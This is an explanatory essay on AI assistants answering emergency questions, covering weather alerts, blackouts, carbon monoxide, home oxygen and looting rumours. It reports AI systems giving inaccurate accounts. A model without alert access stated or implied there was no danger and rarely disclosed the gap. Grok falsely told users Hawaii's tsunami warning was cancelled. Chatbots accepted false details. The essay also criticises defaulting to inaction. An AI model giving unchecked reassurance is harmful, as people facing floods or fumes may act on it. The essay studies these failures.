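If someone in Maryland asks, "Is it safe to stay here tonight?", the assistant should ask for an address, or for permission to use the phone's location, before it looks anything up. The US National Weather Service publishes its alerts through a free online interface that programs can query. It issues tornado warnings, flash flood warnings and other short, local alerts by county, and alerts for larger or slower hazards, such as snowstorms and heat, by its own forecast zones. A program that requests only the alerts for a forecast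 zone may therefore receive a heat alert and miss a tornado warning, as the National Weather Service's *NWS Watch, Warning, and Advisory Geolocation* explains. A query by exact coordinates returns both.

Next, the assistant has to fetch alerts from a source that covers the hazard. The Weather Service's feed leaves out some non-weather emergencies, so an assistant that reads only this feed could find nothing during a chemical fire. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's IPAWS system collects both weather and non-weather alerts, but some local agencies cannot yet post to it and still send their messages through the Weather Service. The Weather Service recommends using more than one source.

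Some messages in a feed are tests, and others no longer apply. American alerts follow OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical standard for warning messages. Every message has a status of "Actual", "Exercise", "System", "Test" or "Draft", and only "Actual" means that everyone in the target area should act. A message can also update or cancel an earlier one, so an assistant that reads a warning without checking later messages may repeat it after the sender has withdrawn it.

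An alert's expiry time applies to the information in the message, not to the hazard, so a river may still be rising after a flood warning expires. Senders may leave the expiry time out, and each recipient then decides when to stop relying on the message. The assistant should look for a newer message or a cancellation before treating a danger as over.

The assistant should state when the agency issued the alert and when the assistant checked it. A check made at 6:05 may be out of date by 6:20, and the user may reread the answer at midnight.

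Last, the assistant has to say what it could not check. It should say "no alert found" only if it queried the right source for the right place and nothing was active. If it had no access, the query failed, or the source does not cover the user's country, it should say "alerts not checked". Programmers can easily confuse the two, because both may reach the model as an empty list. A user who is told "there are no alerts" when the assistant has not checked may go to bed during a flood warning.

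### Replaying 117 real cases

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often a model makes that mistake. The study began in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, was testing Stormwise, a program that gives storm advice through voice assistants. A version without access to alerts stated that none were active, although the Weather Service had issued two.

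To find out how common such errors are, Fadurudeen logged real alerts for four days in late October 2026 and saved them, with the weather at the time, as cases for replay. Of the 117 cases, 69 came from American locations with an active alert, 32 from American locations without one, and 16 from foreign cities that the Weather Service does not cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, answered every case in five set-ups. In two it was given the alert headlines, and in the other three, the "blind" set-ups, it was not. Fadurudeen also varied the instructions to separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the wording.

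An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied that there was an alert or hazard while an official alert was active, and as a false alarm if it gave a severity above "none" when there was no alert.

| Set-up | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Alarm of "moderate" or higher on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, Stormwise's own instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
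| Alerts, neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 |
| Blind, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 |
| Blind, told to disclose that it cannot see alerts | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 |
| Blind, no instructions | 0 of 69, but it gave no advice and only asked what the user was preparing for | Not measured | Not measured |

In Tucson, the blind model had stated outright that there was no alert. Here it only described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, which are harder errors for a user to spot. When the model could see the alerts, it gave no false reassurance. Because each set-up received the same cases, Fadurudeen could apply McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where two set-ups gave different results. Under neutral instructions there were 26 cases in which only the blind model gave false reassurance,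 and none in which only the model with alerts did. The test statistic is (|26 − 0| − 1)² / (26 + 0) = 24.04. A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Telling the blind model to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help. Cases rose from 26 to 31, a difference that could easily be chance (the statistic was only 0.70), and the model made the disclosure in only 12 of 69 answers. Fadurudeen contrasts this with *Failure-Transparent Agents*, in which Zhu and colleagues used a similar instruction to cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. In their tests a tool failed, whereas the blind weather model received no error message or other sign that anything was missing. That may explain the difference, though nobody has tested it.

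On quiet days, the model had the opposite problem and raised too much alarm. With alerts but neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases, although it called 27 of those "minor". The blind model rated the concern "moderate" in almost half. A lukewarm answer can be wrong in both ways, because "No immediate threat, minor concern" understates the danger during a flood warning and overstates it on a dry evening.

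Stormwise's instructions include a sentence for days without alerts, which tells the model to say plainly that none are active and not to invent urgency. In a preregistered follow-up, Fadurudeen added that sentence to the neutral instructions, and alarms on quiet days fell from 28 to 10 of 32. Removing it from Stormwise's full instructions raised them only from 0 to 1. Something else in the full instructions must also prevent these alarms, but it is not yet clear what.

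An early version of the study's data had ten tsunami warnings, all of which turned out to be tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model treated one of them as a test. Stormwise did not filter out test messages, so it could have presented one to a user as real. In three of the 69 alert cases, Stormwise returned no advice, probably because the answer ran into a length limit.

The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. The only person who labelled the answers had also built Stormwise. On a first reading, Fadurudeen marked six of Stormwise's 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance, then wrote more detailed categories and reclassified all six because none denied the alert. Three answers still played the alert down, which might do nearly as much harm as denying it. Even if all the labels are right, finding no errors in 66 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.5%.

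The study also missed the most dangerous weather. No alert had the highest severity, "Extreme", and there were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or wildfire alerts in late October. The computer recording the alerts was in sleep mode for 77% of the four days, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings. Fadurudeen did not score the quality of the advice. The case for giving assistants live alerts is strong, but a model that detected every coastal advisory in October could still fail during a tornado.

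### Hawaii's tsunami warning, hour by hour

A public example of false reassurance came on 29 July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center put Hawaii under a tsunami warning at 2:43 p.m. local time, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. Big Island Video News' *Tsunami Warning for Hawaiʻi Downgraded to Advisory* (2025) reports that officials ordered people out of low-lying coastal areas before the first waves, due at 7:17 p.m.

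The warning was still active that evening when Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, told users that the centre had cancelled it at 3:23 p.m. Grok also wrote that there had been no significant waves or impacts and that Hawaii was safe. Four minutes later, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

The centre reduced the warning to an advisory at 10:39 p.m., according to the Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *11:45 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025). This was more than seven hours after the cancellation Grok had reported. Kauai County gave the all-clear for its evacuation zones at 11:15 p.m., and the advisory ended at about 9 the next morning. Maui Now's *"All Clear" on Maui* (2025) reports that there was no major damage, but that the water at Kahului had dropped by 15 feet.

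Grok's claim should have looked doubtful, since the supposed cancellation came almost four hours before the first waves were due. An assistant should get a warning's status from the agency that issued it, not from posts about it, and report that status exactly. At midnight a family on Kauai could go home, but a boat owner still had to stay away from the harbour, so a plain yes to "Is the tsunami over?" would have misled the boat owner.

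Users also complained about the AI summaries in Google Search. One critic had triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to the search. A Google spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly and was by then showing a dedicated tsunami alert. Complaints like these show that such errors happen, but not how often.

### Accuracy on events a few hours old

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. Each question had five options, and the test ran for two weeks in February 2026. Four chatbots answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%, and GPT-5 reached 85%. In a one-day comparison without answer options, average accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%. People in a storm will ask questions without answer options,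 so the lower figure is probably closer to the accuracy they would get.

More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong page or no useful page. Often the wrong page was on the right topic but gave a different figure, date or place. Searches that found nothing useful were concentrated on very local details, such as incidents in a single village, which are what people ask about in an emergency. A county's notice about one closed bridge is also likely to be harder to find online than a BBC story.

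The chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. In their Hindi answers, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear. Still, someone who asks in Hindi about a local flood has reason to check the source.

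The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false detail. On one set of American questions, four models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. One question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe asked who the six survivors were, and a plausible wrong option described the nine people who had died. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet spotted 78% of the false details but still answered only 46% of the questions correctly.

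Suzgun and colleagues designed these questions to mislead, and the companies have since released newer models, so the rates may not apply to ordinary users today. But frightened people often include an unconfirmed claim in a question without meaning to, as in "Which road is open now that the dam has burst?"

### Answering a question about a rumour

Rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, according to Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026). An assistant can make this worse by searching for evidence that fits the rumour. If it searches for "dam burst evacuation", it may find pages about another dam or people repeating the rumour. It should look up the current state of the dam named in the rumour.

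Suppose that it has rained for two days, and a woman who lives below a reservoir hears from her neighbour that the dam has burst, much as people did in flooded Port Jervis. At 9:40 p.m. she asks an assistant which way to drive. The assistant has her address and can read the Weather Service's alerts, but the county's emergency page won't load. It could reply:

> Because you live below the dam, go to higher ground now, on foot if that's quicker, and take anyone who needs help. Don't walk or drive through moving water. Once you're there, call the county emergency line, or 911 if you see the water rising fast. If officials give different instructions, follow theirs. I can't confirm that the dam has burst, and I don't know what condition it's in. I found no flash flood warning and no statement from the dam's operator, but if it failed in the last few minutes, there may not be an alert yet. At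 9:42 p.m. the National Weather Service had a flood watch for your address until 6 a.m., which means flooding is possible. The county's emergency page didn't load, so I couldn't check for an evacuation order. If you tell other people that the dam has burst, say that it isn't confirmed.

The advice to leave holds whether or not the rumour is true, because an hour on a hill is a minor inconvenience if the dam is sound and may save her life if it isn't. The advice would change if the journey itself were dangerous, for example if the only way out crossed a flooded road and her apartment was on the fifth floor.

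Assistants should be more suspicious of reassuring rumours. If a user has heard that officials cancelled an evacuation order, the assistant should tell her to stay away until it has found the official announcement. Predictions, such as the rumour of a coming blackout that spread in November 2026, are harder to check because no agency can promise that the power will stay on. The assistant can say only whether the grid operator or the government has announced anything, and when it checked.

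### What a blackout does to the assistant

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. In Spain, mobile data kept working for about two hours and phone calls for about four, according to *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), a presentation for the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix.

*How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (Kehoe, 2025) tracks the failure using signal data from users' phones. Before the blackout, fewer than 0.5% of users had no service. Small masts with little or no backup power failed within half an hour. After two hours, about 12% of users on the worst-affected network had no service. The losses then slowed for a while because larger masts had batteries that lasted several hours. Between 9 and 10 p.m., more than half of users in many regions had no service, and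 in parts of Andalusia that was still true at 6 the next morning.

These accounts seem to disagree about the first few hours because Kehoe counted only phones with no signal at all. A phone can show a signal when its data connection is too slow to use. Home Wi-Fi had failed, so people moved onto the mobile networks all at once, while operators were switching off 5G to save power and prioritising calls and texts. An AI assistant can therefore become unreachable well before the phone stops making calls.

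Whether a user loses service depends a lot on the phone company. Kehoe's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025) reports that in Portugal the share of users without service peaked at about 16% on MEO's network, nearly 30% on NOS's, almost 70% on Vodafone's and more than 90% on DIGI's. A user who has lost the connection might get it back by borrowing a phone from a neighbour on a different network.

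The internet kept running, although traffic to the region's core infrastructure fell by up to 70%, according to the Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out*. An assistant's servers, which may be in another country, can keep working while the people who need them cannot connect.

Spain plans to make operators keep mobile service running for at least four hours in a blackout. The minister responsible said in June 2026 that the rule would cover calls and data and would pass before the end of the year, Ara (2026) reports. Operators would have to cover half the population in the first year, according to Engadget's *Spain will require carriers to keep mobile networks live during power outages*. In the April 2025 blackout, four hours of backup would have lasted until 4:33 p.m., but power did not return to ESpanix until around midnight.

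During a large blackout, an assistant should write each answer as if it might be the last to get through. The answer should be short plain text that starts with the most urgent step and includes when the assistant last checked for alerts. The assistant should also tell the user what would change the advice ("leave if water reaches the road") and where to get news without the internet. National radio stayed on the air throughout the blackout in Spain, though some regional stations went silent as the hours passed.

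### Models stored on a device, and what to save beforehand

Some language models can run without an internet connection. *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse* (Williams, 2026) describes one such chatbot, Survival LLM, which draws on survival manuals, medical references, government documents and nearly a million Wikipedia articles. Its answers link to survival references stored with it, which the user can check. The user has to download it while the internet still works, and the computer needs power.

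The quality of the answers depends on how much memory the computer has. With less than 32 GB, the program installs a model that answered 14 of 22 test questions correctly. A larger model got 21 right but needs at least 128 GB, far more than most home computers have. The test was small, but a model that got about a third of the questions wrong is a poor choice as someone's only source on whether water is safe to drink.

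A stored model of any size can explain how to purify water or treat a burn, but when asked about alerts it must always answer "not checked". Users may not notice the difference because its answers can still sound well informed without live information. With web search switched off, the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested still answered 51% to 61% of the American news questions correctly, partly from background knowledge and partly by guessing among five options. Fadurudeen found that instructing a model to disclose this gap often fails. It would be safer for the program to print "I cannot see current alerts" above every answer about present danger than to rely on the model to mention it.

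Mercado (2026), in *How to fact-check during and after a disaster*, advises people to decide whom they trust before a disaster, and puts the local emergency agency first on the list. An assistant can help with this on an ordinary day. A household should have these things on paper as well as on a phone:

- the local emergency agency's phone number and the radio station that carries its announcements;
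- the home's evacuation zone, two routes out, and a map that works offline;
- a doctor's or pharmacist's instructions for essential medicines and medical devices, including what to do without power;
- the addresses of nearby relatives, and a place to meet if nobody can call.

It also needs a battery-powered radio, a charged power bank and some cash, because electronic payments in Spain stopped as soon as the power failed. The meeting place matters even for people with good equipment. ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but Beck Peccoz says it was "completely useless" that day because every other phone was offline.

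## Advice on the physical dangers of a blackout

An assistant can give much of the most important advice in a power cut without live information, because facts such as the safe distance for a generator stay the same. In several well-documented blackouts, people died mainly of cold, heat, existing illness, and fumes from fuel they burned in place of electricity.

### What kills people when the power fails

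New York's 2003 blackout was deadly even though there was no widespread crime. The power failed at about 4:10 p.m. on a day when temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), and it did not return to the whole city until the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Using the city's death records from 1987 to 2005, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that about 90 more people died than would be expected for the weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%. Disease probably accounted for most of the extra deaths, because it kills far more people than accidents do on a normal day. The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, so the blackout did not just bring deaths forward by a few days.

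Prezant, Clair and colleagues report in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* that ambulance calls for breathing and heart problems increased, and that some patients went to hospital because their breathing devices had stopped.

Cold caused most of the deaths in the Texas winter storm of February 2021, which cut power to nearly 4.5 million homes and businesses. Insurance Journal (2022) breaks down the state's final count of 246 deaths: 161 people died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses that got worse (for example because dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped), 22 on dangerous roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and 9 after falls. No deaths were attributed to violence. Of those who died of cold, 125 were 60 or older. The count covers the whole storm, so some of these people, such as drivers on icy roads, might have died even if the power had stayed on. The count may also be far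 too low. Svitek (2022) mentions a BuzzFeed investigation that put the true toll at four or five times the official figure, which was then 151.

Carbon monoxide is an invisible gas with no smell that forms when fuel burns. It caused few of the Texas deaths but many injuries. ProPublica reports that more than 1,400 people sought emergency care for it in about a week, 42% of them children. Some families had lit charcoal grills indoors, and one woman had run her car in the garage to keep warm and charge her phone. During an ice storm in Kentucky in 2009, emergency departments had 202 visits for carbon monoxide poisoning, compared with 11 in the same period a year earlier, according to *US Emergency Department Use and Operations Amid Natural Disasters*.

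Generators also cause carbon monoxide poisoning in hot weather. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Louisiana ran generators to cool their homes while temperatures stayed above 90°F for more than two weeks. Of the 31 deaths the state had recorded by the following January, nine involved carbon monoxide and nine involved heat, according to the Texas Observer's *Nobody Warned Texans About the Public Health Risks of the Winter Storm*.

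The Iberian blackout of April 2025 came in mild weather. Officials confirmed eight deaths, half of them from fumes or fire. Two studies compared total deaths with a statistical model's prediction to look for deaths that nobody had linked to the blackout. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, but the 95% interval ran from −35 to 330, so this could be chance. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167, with an interval from 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. It describes the Spanish figure as a rise of 2.4%. That looks too low, because the first study's model predicted 3,483 deaths in those three days, and 167 more would be a rise of nearly 5%.

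Both teams found the extra deaths on the two days after the blackout, not on the day itself. They disagree about who was most at risk. Konstantinoudis and Riou found the largest increase among women aged 85 and over, while García-García and colleagues found it among people aged 65 to 84. Over the whole week the increase was no longer clear, possibly because some very frail people had died a few days early. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from New York. The three days from 28 April ranked only twelfth among the 162 three-day periods that García-García and colleagues compared, most of which came from years without a national blackout.

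Frail people are also at risk in places with staff to look after them. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* studied residents of Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. The odds that a resident would die within a week were about 25% higher in homes that had lost power.

### The official rules and the reasons for them

Most of the American rules are on two federal pages, CDC's *What to Do to Protect Yourself During a Power Outage* and the government's general *Power Outages* page. The figure for water comes from FLASH's *How to plan for a power outage and use generators safely*.

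| Subject | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | Run them outdoors only, at least 20 feet (6 metres) from any window, door or vent. Never run one in a garage, even with the door open. | Exhaust drifts indoors and builds up faster than an open door can clear it. |
| Grills, camp stoves and gas ovens | Never use a charcoal grill or camp stove indoors, and never heat a home with a gas oven. | They also produce carbon monoxide, and charcoal still gives it off after the flames have died down. |
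| Refrigerator | Keep it shut. After 4 hours without power, throw out meat, fish, eggs, leftovers and other perishable food. | Bacteria multiply quickly above 40°F (4°C), and opening the door lets warm air in. |
| Freezer | Food keeps for 48 hours if the freezer is full and 24 if it is half full. Refreeze food only if it still has ice crystals and feels refrigerator-cold. | Frozen food keeps the food around it cold. |
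| Refrigerated medicine | Replace it after a day without power, unless the label says otherwise. If someone's life depends on it, use it until a new supply arrives. | Warmth can weaken a drug, but going without it may be worse. |
| Water | Allow one gallon (3.8 litres) per person per day for at least three days. Drink only bottled, boiled or treated water if the supply may be unsafe. | Pumps and purification can stop, and people need water for cooking and washing too. |
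| Cold | Get medical help at once if someone's body temperature is below 95°F (35°C). | Hypothermia is a medical emergency. |
| Heat | Go somewhere air-conditioned or take cool showers. Don't rely on a fan. | In heat stroke, body temperature can reach 106°F (41°C) in 10 to 15 minutes. |
| Light | Use flashlights. If candles are the only option, stay with them. | An unattended candle can start a fire. |
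| Fallen power lines | Never touch one, or drive through standing water that has one in it. | The line may still be live. |

The generator rule is worth following even when rain and a short extension cord make it seem excessive. The exhaust from a 5.5-kilowatt generator contains as much carbon monoxide as that of six cars, according to *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning and Flooding*. *Power Outages, Extreme Events and Health* cites a study of carbon monoxide poisoning in disasters in which generators caused 83% of the deaths.

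An assistant has to consider safety rules together, because following one can lead someone to break another. A family told to boil their water may bring a camp stove into the kitchen if their electric stove has no power. Advice to keep warm can also lead people to burn fuel indoors. CDC's list of heat sources for an outage includes "portable space heaters", but an electric one won't work and one that burns fuel can produce carbon monoxide. An assistant should suggest coats, blankets and a heated building first, and say in the same message that nobody should run an engine or light a grill indoors.

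An assistant does not need to treat every number as exact. CDC's four-hour limit for the refrigerator is a substitute for knowing the temperature. The *Power Outages* page advises using a thermometer and throwing out food that has been at 40°F or above for two hours. Users with a thermometer can follow that rule, and those without one should use the four-hour limit.

Carbon monoxide poisoning is also easy to mistake for something else because it causes headache, dizziness, nausea and vomiting. In Houston, Shalemu Bekele found his wife slumped in their running car. When he began to feel ill too, he wondered whether the eggs he had cooked for breakfast were to blame. In Austin, a pregnant woman thought her weakness came from the pregnancy. If a user writes during a blackout that the whole family is vomiting and asks whether the chicken had gone bad, the assistant should first tell everyone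 to go outside and call the emergency number from there.

### What to ask first

An assistant can order its questions roughly by how quickly each danger can kill.

1. Is anyone hard to wake, confused, struggling to breathe or in chest pain, and is anything burning or running indoors? If so, everyone who can should get out of the fumes, and someone should call the emergency number.
2. Does anyone depend on a powered device, on dialysis or on refrigerated medicine, and how long will it last? In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighbourhoods the figure is nearly 17%.
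3. How hot or cold is it indoors, and is anyone there very young, old or ill? If the home is becoming dangerous, they should go somewhere with heating or cooling while the journey is still safe.
4. Is there safe water, and has the food stayed cold? In tall buildings the taps may run dry even when the city's supply is fine. The 2003 blackout stopped the pumps in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.
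5. Who knows where the user is, and who nearby might need a visit?

If anyone is already ill, the user should give someone outside the home the address straight away. Bekele's wife was on the phone to a friend in Colorado when she collapsed. The friend knew something was wrong but didn't know where the family lived, and spent hours searching social media for relatives who could direct an ambulance. The family lay unconscious for more than 12 hours, and Bekele's wife and daughter died.

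If an assistant advises someone to leave, it should also warn them about driving. All 11,600 of New York's traffic signals went out in 2003, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. A driver should be ready to stop at every dark junction and allow much longer than usual for the trip.

An assistant should start with advice that holds whatever the answers to the five questions are, then ask only for the one or two facts that would change the plan. If it asked all five questions one at a time, each would need a reply that might not get through, and the screen would drain the battery while the user read and typed. It should say "take the generator outside now" and leave any explanation of how carbon monoxide affects the blood for later. A brief reason is worth including where it prevents a likely mistake, such as "an open garage door isn't enough".

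### Six hours of oxygen

Suppose a man in Ohio writes at 8 p.m. that the power is out, that his mother's oxygen concentrator has six hours of battery left, and that his phone is at 15%. A concentrator takes in ordinary air and removes most of the nitrogen, so that the patient breathes air with much more oxygen in it. It makes oxygen only while it has power. The assistant could reply:

> If she's struggling to breathe, confused or hard to wake, or if she has chest pain or her lips look blue or grey, call 911 now and say she's on home oxygen. If not, call her oxygen supplier's emergency number and ask for cylinders. If you don't have a cylinder or another source of power by 11 p.m., take her to the nearest hospital, and bring the charger. Don't change her oxygen setting unless her doctor has told you to. Keep candles, cigarettes and gas flames away from her. Do you have a spare cylinder, and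 how long is the drive to the hospital?

The symptoms come first because if she has any of them, she shouldn't wait, even with six hours of battery. The warning about candles is there because people light candles in blackouts, and things burn faster in extra oxygen.

The 11 p.m. deadline assumes that the hospital is normally half an hour away and that the battery will last until 2 a.m. The assistant doubles the journey to an hour because the traffic signals are out, then keeps two hours in reserve for a blocked road or a long wait at the door. If the son replies that the drive normally takes 90 minutes, the journey could take three hours, so they should leave by 9 p.m. to keep the same reserve. These margins are a judgement, and a longer reserve would be sensible in snow. The six-hour battery estimate may also be wrong, because batteries weaken with age and run down faster at higher settings.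 The assistant should next ask whether the estimate comes from the display or the manual.

If the son can't get through to 911, he should try a landline or a neighbour's phone on another network, and send someone to the nearest fire station. If his mother has any of the danger signs and no ambulance is coming, he should drive her to the hospital, ideally with someone beside her to watch her breathing. If they have a spare cylinder, they should take it, secured so that it can't roll.

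If they can't travel, he needs another source of power. Some portable concentrators run from a car's socket with the manufacturer's adapter, but the car has to be outdoors and away from the windows. A neighbour's generator might also work, at the full 20 feet and with a heavy-duty cord long enough to reach. If the power runs out anyway, he should switch her to the cylinder at her prescribed setting. If there is no cylinder, he should help her sit upright and rest, and keep trying to reach help. Some patients can manage for a while without extra oxygen, but the assistant shouldn't guess whether she is one of them.

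Much of this is easier to arrange in advance. The NYC Health Department advises people who use such equipment to register with their electricity company, which can warn them of expected power problems, and to keep backup batteries or oxygen tanks.

### Why neighbours are useful

In the plan for the son and his mother, a neighbour might provide a phone, a car or a generator, or help as a second adult. Most disaster research finds that people are willing to help, so an assistant has good reason to suggest asking neighbours.

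Neighbours may also notice that someone has gone quiet. A person with hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning may be unconscious or too confused to call for help. *Acute Carbon Monoxide Poisoning in a Filipino Household* describes a family who had put a generator inside their house after a typhoon. Neighbours found all eight people in the house unresponsive. Three were dead, but the other five reached hospital. The case shows why a knock on the door can be more useful than a phone call, though not how often neighbours arrive in time. In Houston, a neighbour with no medical training could have given an ambulance the address.

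In tall buildings, people on the upper floors may have no lift and no running water. The 2003 blackout in the northern United States led to 800 lift rescues, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*. Someone who can manage the stairs can take water to people who can't and check whether they have their medicine.

The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Power Outages* advises residents to check on their neighbours, and mentions older adults and young children. In Skinner's *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US* (2026), James Kendra, a director of the Disaster Research Center, says that knowing your neighbours is a form of preparedness and that practically every study of disaster has shown the importance of self-help groups. That is good evidence that such groups matter, but it doesn't show how many deaths welfare checks prevent.

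On a freezing night, an assistant might say, "If you can do it safely, knock on older neighbours' doors before bed and again in the morning. Try to see and talk to them, and listen for an engine running indoors." Someone who is already ill or looking after a patient should ask for a visit instead.

### What developers' rules require when life is at risk

The electricity company's assistant in the earlier example could discuss only billing and repairs. If it runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic limits how far the company can restrict it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that by default, whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should always "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when there is a risk to human life. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't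 help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

Because the rule requires either a referral to emergency services or safety information, an assistant that replies only "call 911" has followed it, even if the user has just explained that the call won't connect. But elsewhere in the document, Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and lists poor answers to medical questions "out of excessive caution" among the failures it wants to avoid. In a blackout, the assistant should give both the referral and the safety information.

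OpenAI's public rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), include "platform" level rules that neither developers nor users can override. In the April 2025 version, one of these is to avoid behaviour that could cause direct physical harm. But this is weaker than a duty to help, because a billing assistant that ignores a question about a failing ventilator didn't cause the failure. That version also tells the model to default to inaction when two platform-level principles conflict. Such conflicts should be rare in a blackout, but inaction is a poor default when a patient's medical device is running out of battery.

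An electricity company can do better than either document requires by instructing its assistant to include the emergency number, the estimated repair time and the nearest place with power in its reply if anyone in the home depends on a medical device. The son in Ohio needs the repair estimate to decide whether to leave, and the company may be the only one that has it.

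## Advice about danger from other people

Cold, heat and fumes are the main causes of death in a blackout, but users will also ask about looters, strangers and neighbours. Suppose a man writes during an outage, "My cousin says they're looting a few streets away. Should I be worried?" The assistant can't see the street, so it has to decide how much to trust the cousin's story.

### How much a looting story should change the estimate

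According to Quarantelli, 70% to 90% of people in a stricken area hear looting stories, so one more story is weak evidence of looting. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how weak. The example below uses 80%, the middle of Quarantelli's range, and its other numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 neighbourhoods like this man's, and one resident in each. Burglars are breaking into homes in 20 of the neighbourhoods, so before he hears anything the probability of looting nearby is 2%. Where there is looting, 95% of residents hear a story about it, which makes 19 people. In the other 980 neighbourhoods 80% hear a story anyway, which makes 784. Of the 803 people who have heard a story, only 19 live near any looting:

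(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.019 / 0.803 ≈ 2.4%

The cousin's story therefore raises the estimate from 2% to about 2.4%.

Better evidence changes the probability of looting nearby much more. Suppose a neighbour tells the man that she watched someone force a door on the next street. Perhaps 30% of residents would get a first-hand account like that if there were looting nearby, and 1% if there were none. The 1% allows for other explanations, such as a homeowner who had lost his keys, or people searching for survivors, who Quarantelli mentions sometimes break into locked buildings. Six residents near looting and about ten with no looting nearby would then have such an account, so the probability is about 38%.

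The ratio between the two percentages, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much a report should change the estimate. The table applies this ratio to four kinds of report, starting from estimates of 2% and 20%.

| Report | Chance of hearing it if there is looting | Chance if there is none | Ratio | Starting from 2% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A story going round | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 2.4% | 23% |
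| An official repeating such stories | 60% | 30% | 2 | 3.9% | 33% |
| A first-hand account of a break-in | 30% | 1% | 30 | 38% | 88% |
| A police record of a burglary at a nearby address | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 91% | 99% |

An estimate of 20% might be reasonable for a poor district that has been empty and unpatrolled for two weeks. The rumour adds little information there too, so the assistant learns more by asking about the district than about what people are saying.

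Claims from the police are not always based on police evidence. According to Quarantelli, officials may believe looting stories even when their own forces have reported no looting. Sun (2013), in *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades*, recalls that after Hurricane Katrina the head of the New Orleans police said that babies were being raped in the Superdome, a story that nobody substantiated. An assistant should therefore check whether a police claim includes an address, a time and an officer who went there.

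Ten posts about looting are usually weaker evidence than ten independent reports, because most of them repeat each other. If the man multiplied the odds by 1.19 for each post, his estimate would rise from 2% to about 10%, but that would be right only if ten people had found out separately.

Even if there is looting nearby, his own house may not be burgled. If burglars enter one home in 50 on the streets they target, the risk to his house, given the cousin's story, is about 1 in 2,100. The assistant could tell him, "Stories like that go round after almost every disaster, so on its own it isn't much evidence. Did your cousin see it happen?"

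### "Looting" and "finding"

Even an eyewitness report can contain a judgement that the listener doesn't notice. Captions on photographs from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina described Black residents as "looting" and white residents as "finding", though they were doing the same thing. Tierney and colleagues add that news organisations could do little to check what was happening in many of the stricken areas, and that the reports relied more on rumour than on direct observation.

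If a user writes that "looters" are outside, the assistant should ask what the people are doing rather than accept someone else's opinion of them. The user learns a lot about the risk to homes if someone is trying the back doors of houses, but very little if someone is wading out of a flooded shop with bottled water. The strangers' race is no evidence of what they are doing or of the risk to homes.

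Scientific American's *There Goes Hurricane Florence; Here Come the Disaster Myths* criticises a Florida television station for presenting an isolated incident as the start of a crime wave, under the headline "Looting already starts as Florence arrives". An assistant summarising the station's page for someone deciding whether to evacuate should say that it describes a single incident, because otherwise the summary would exaggerate the danger.

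### Fear of looting as a reason to stay

Stories like these can keep people in the path of a storm. In Chapman University's *Fleeing Death* (2018), a survey of Americans, the most common reason for not evacuating was to protect the home from looting (43%), followed by pets and confidence from surviving earlier storms (34% each), and cost (32%).

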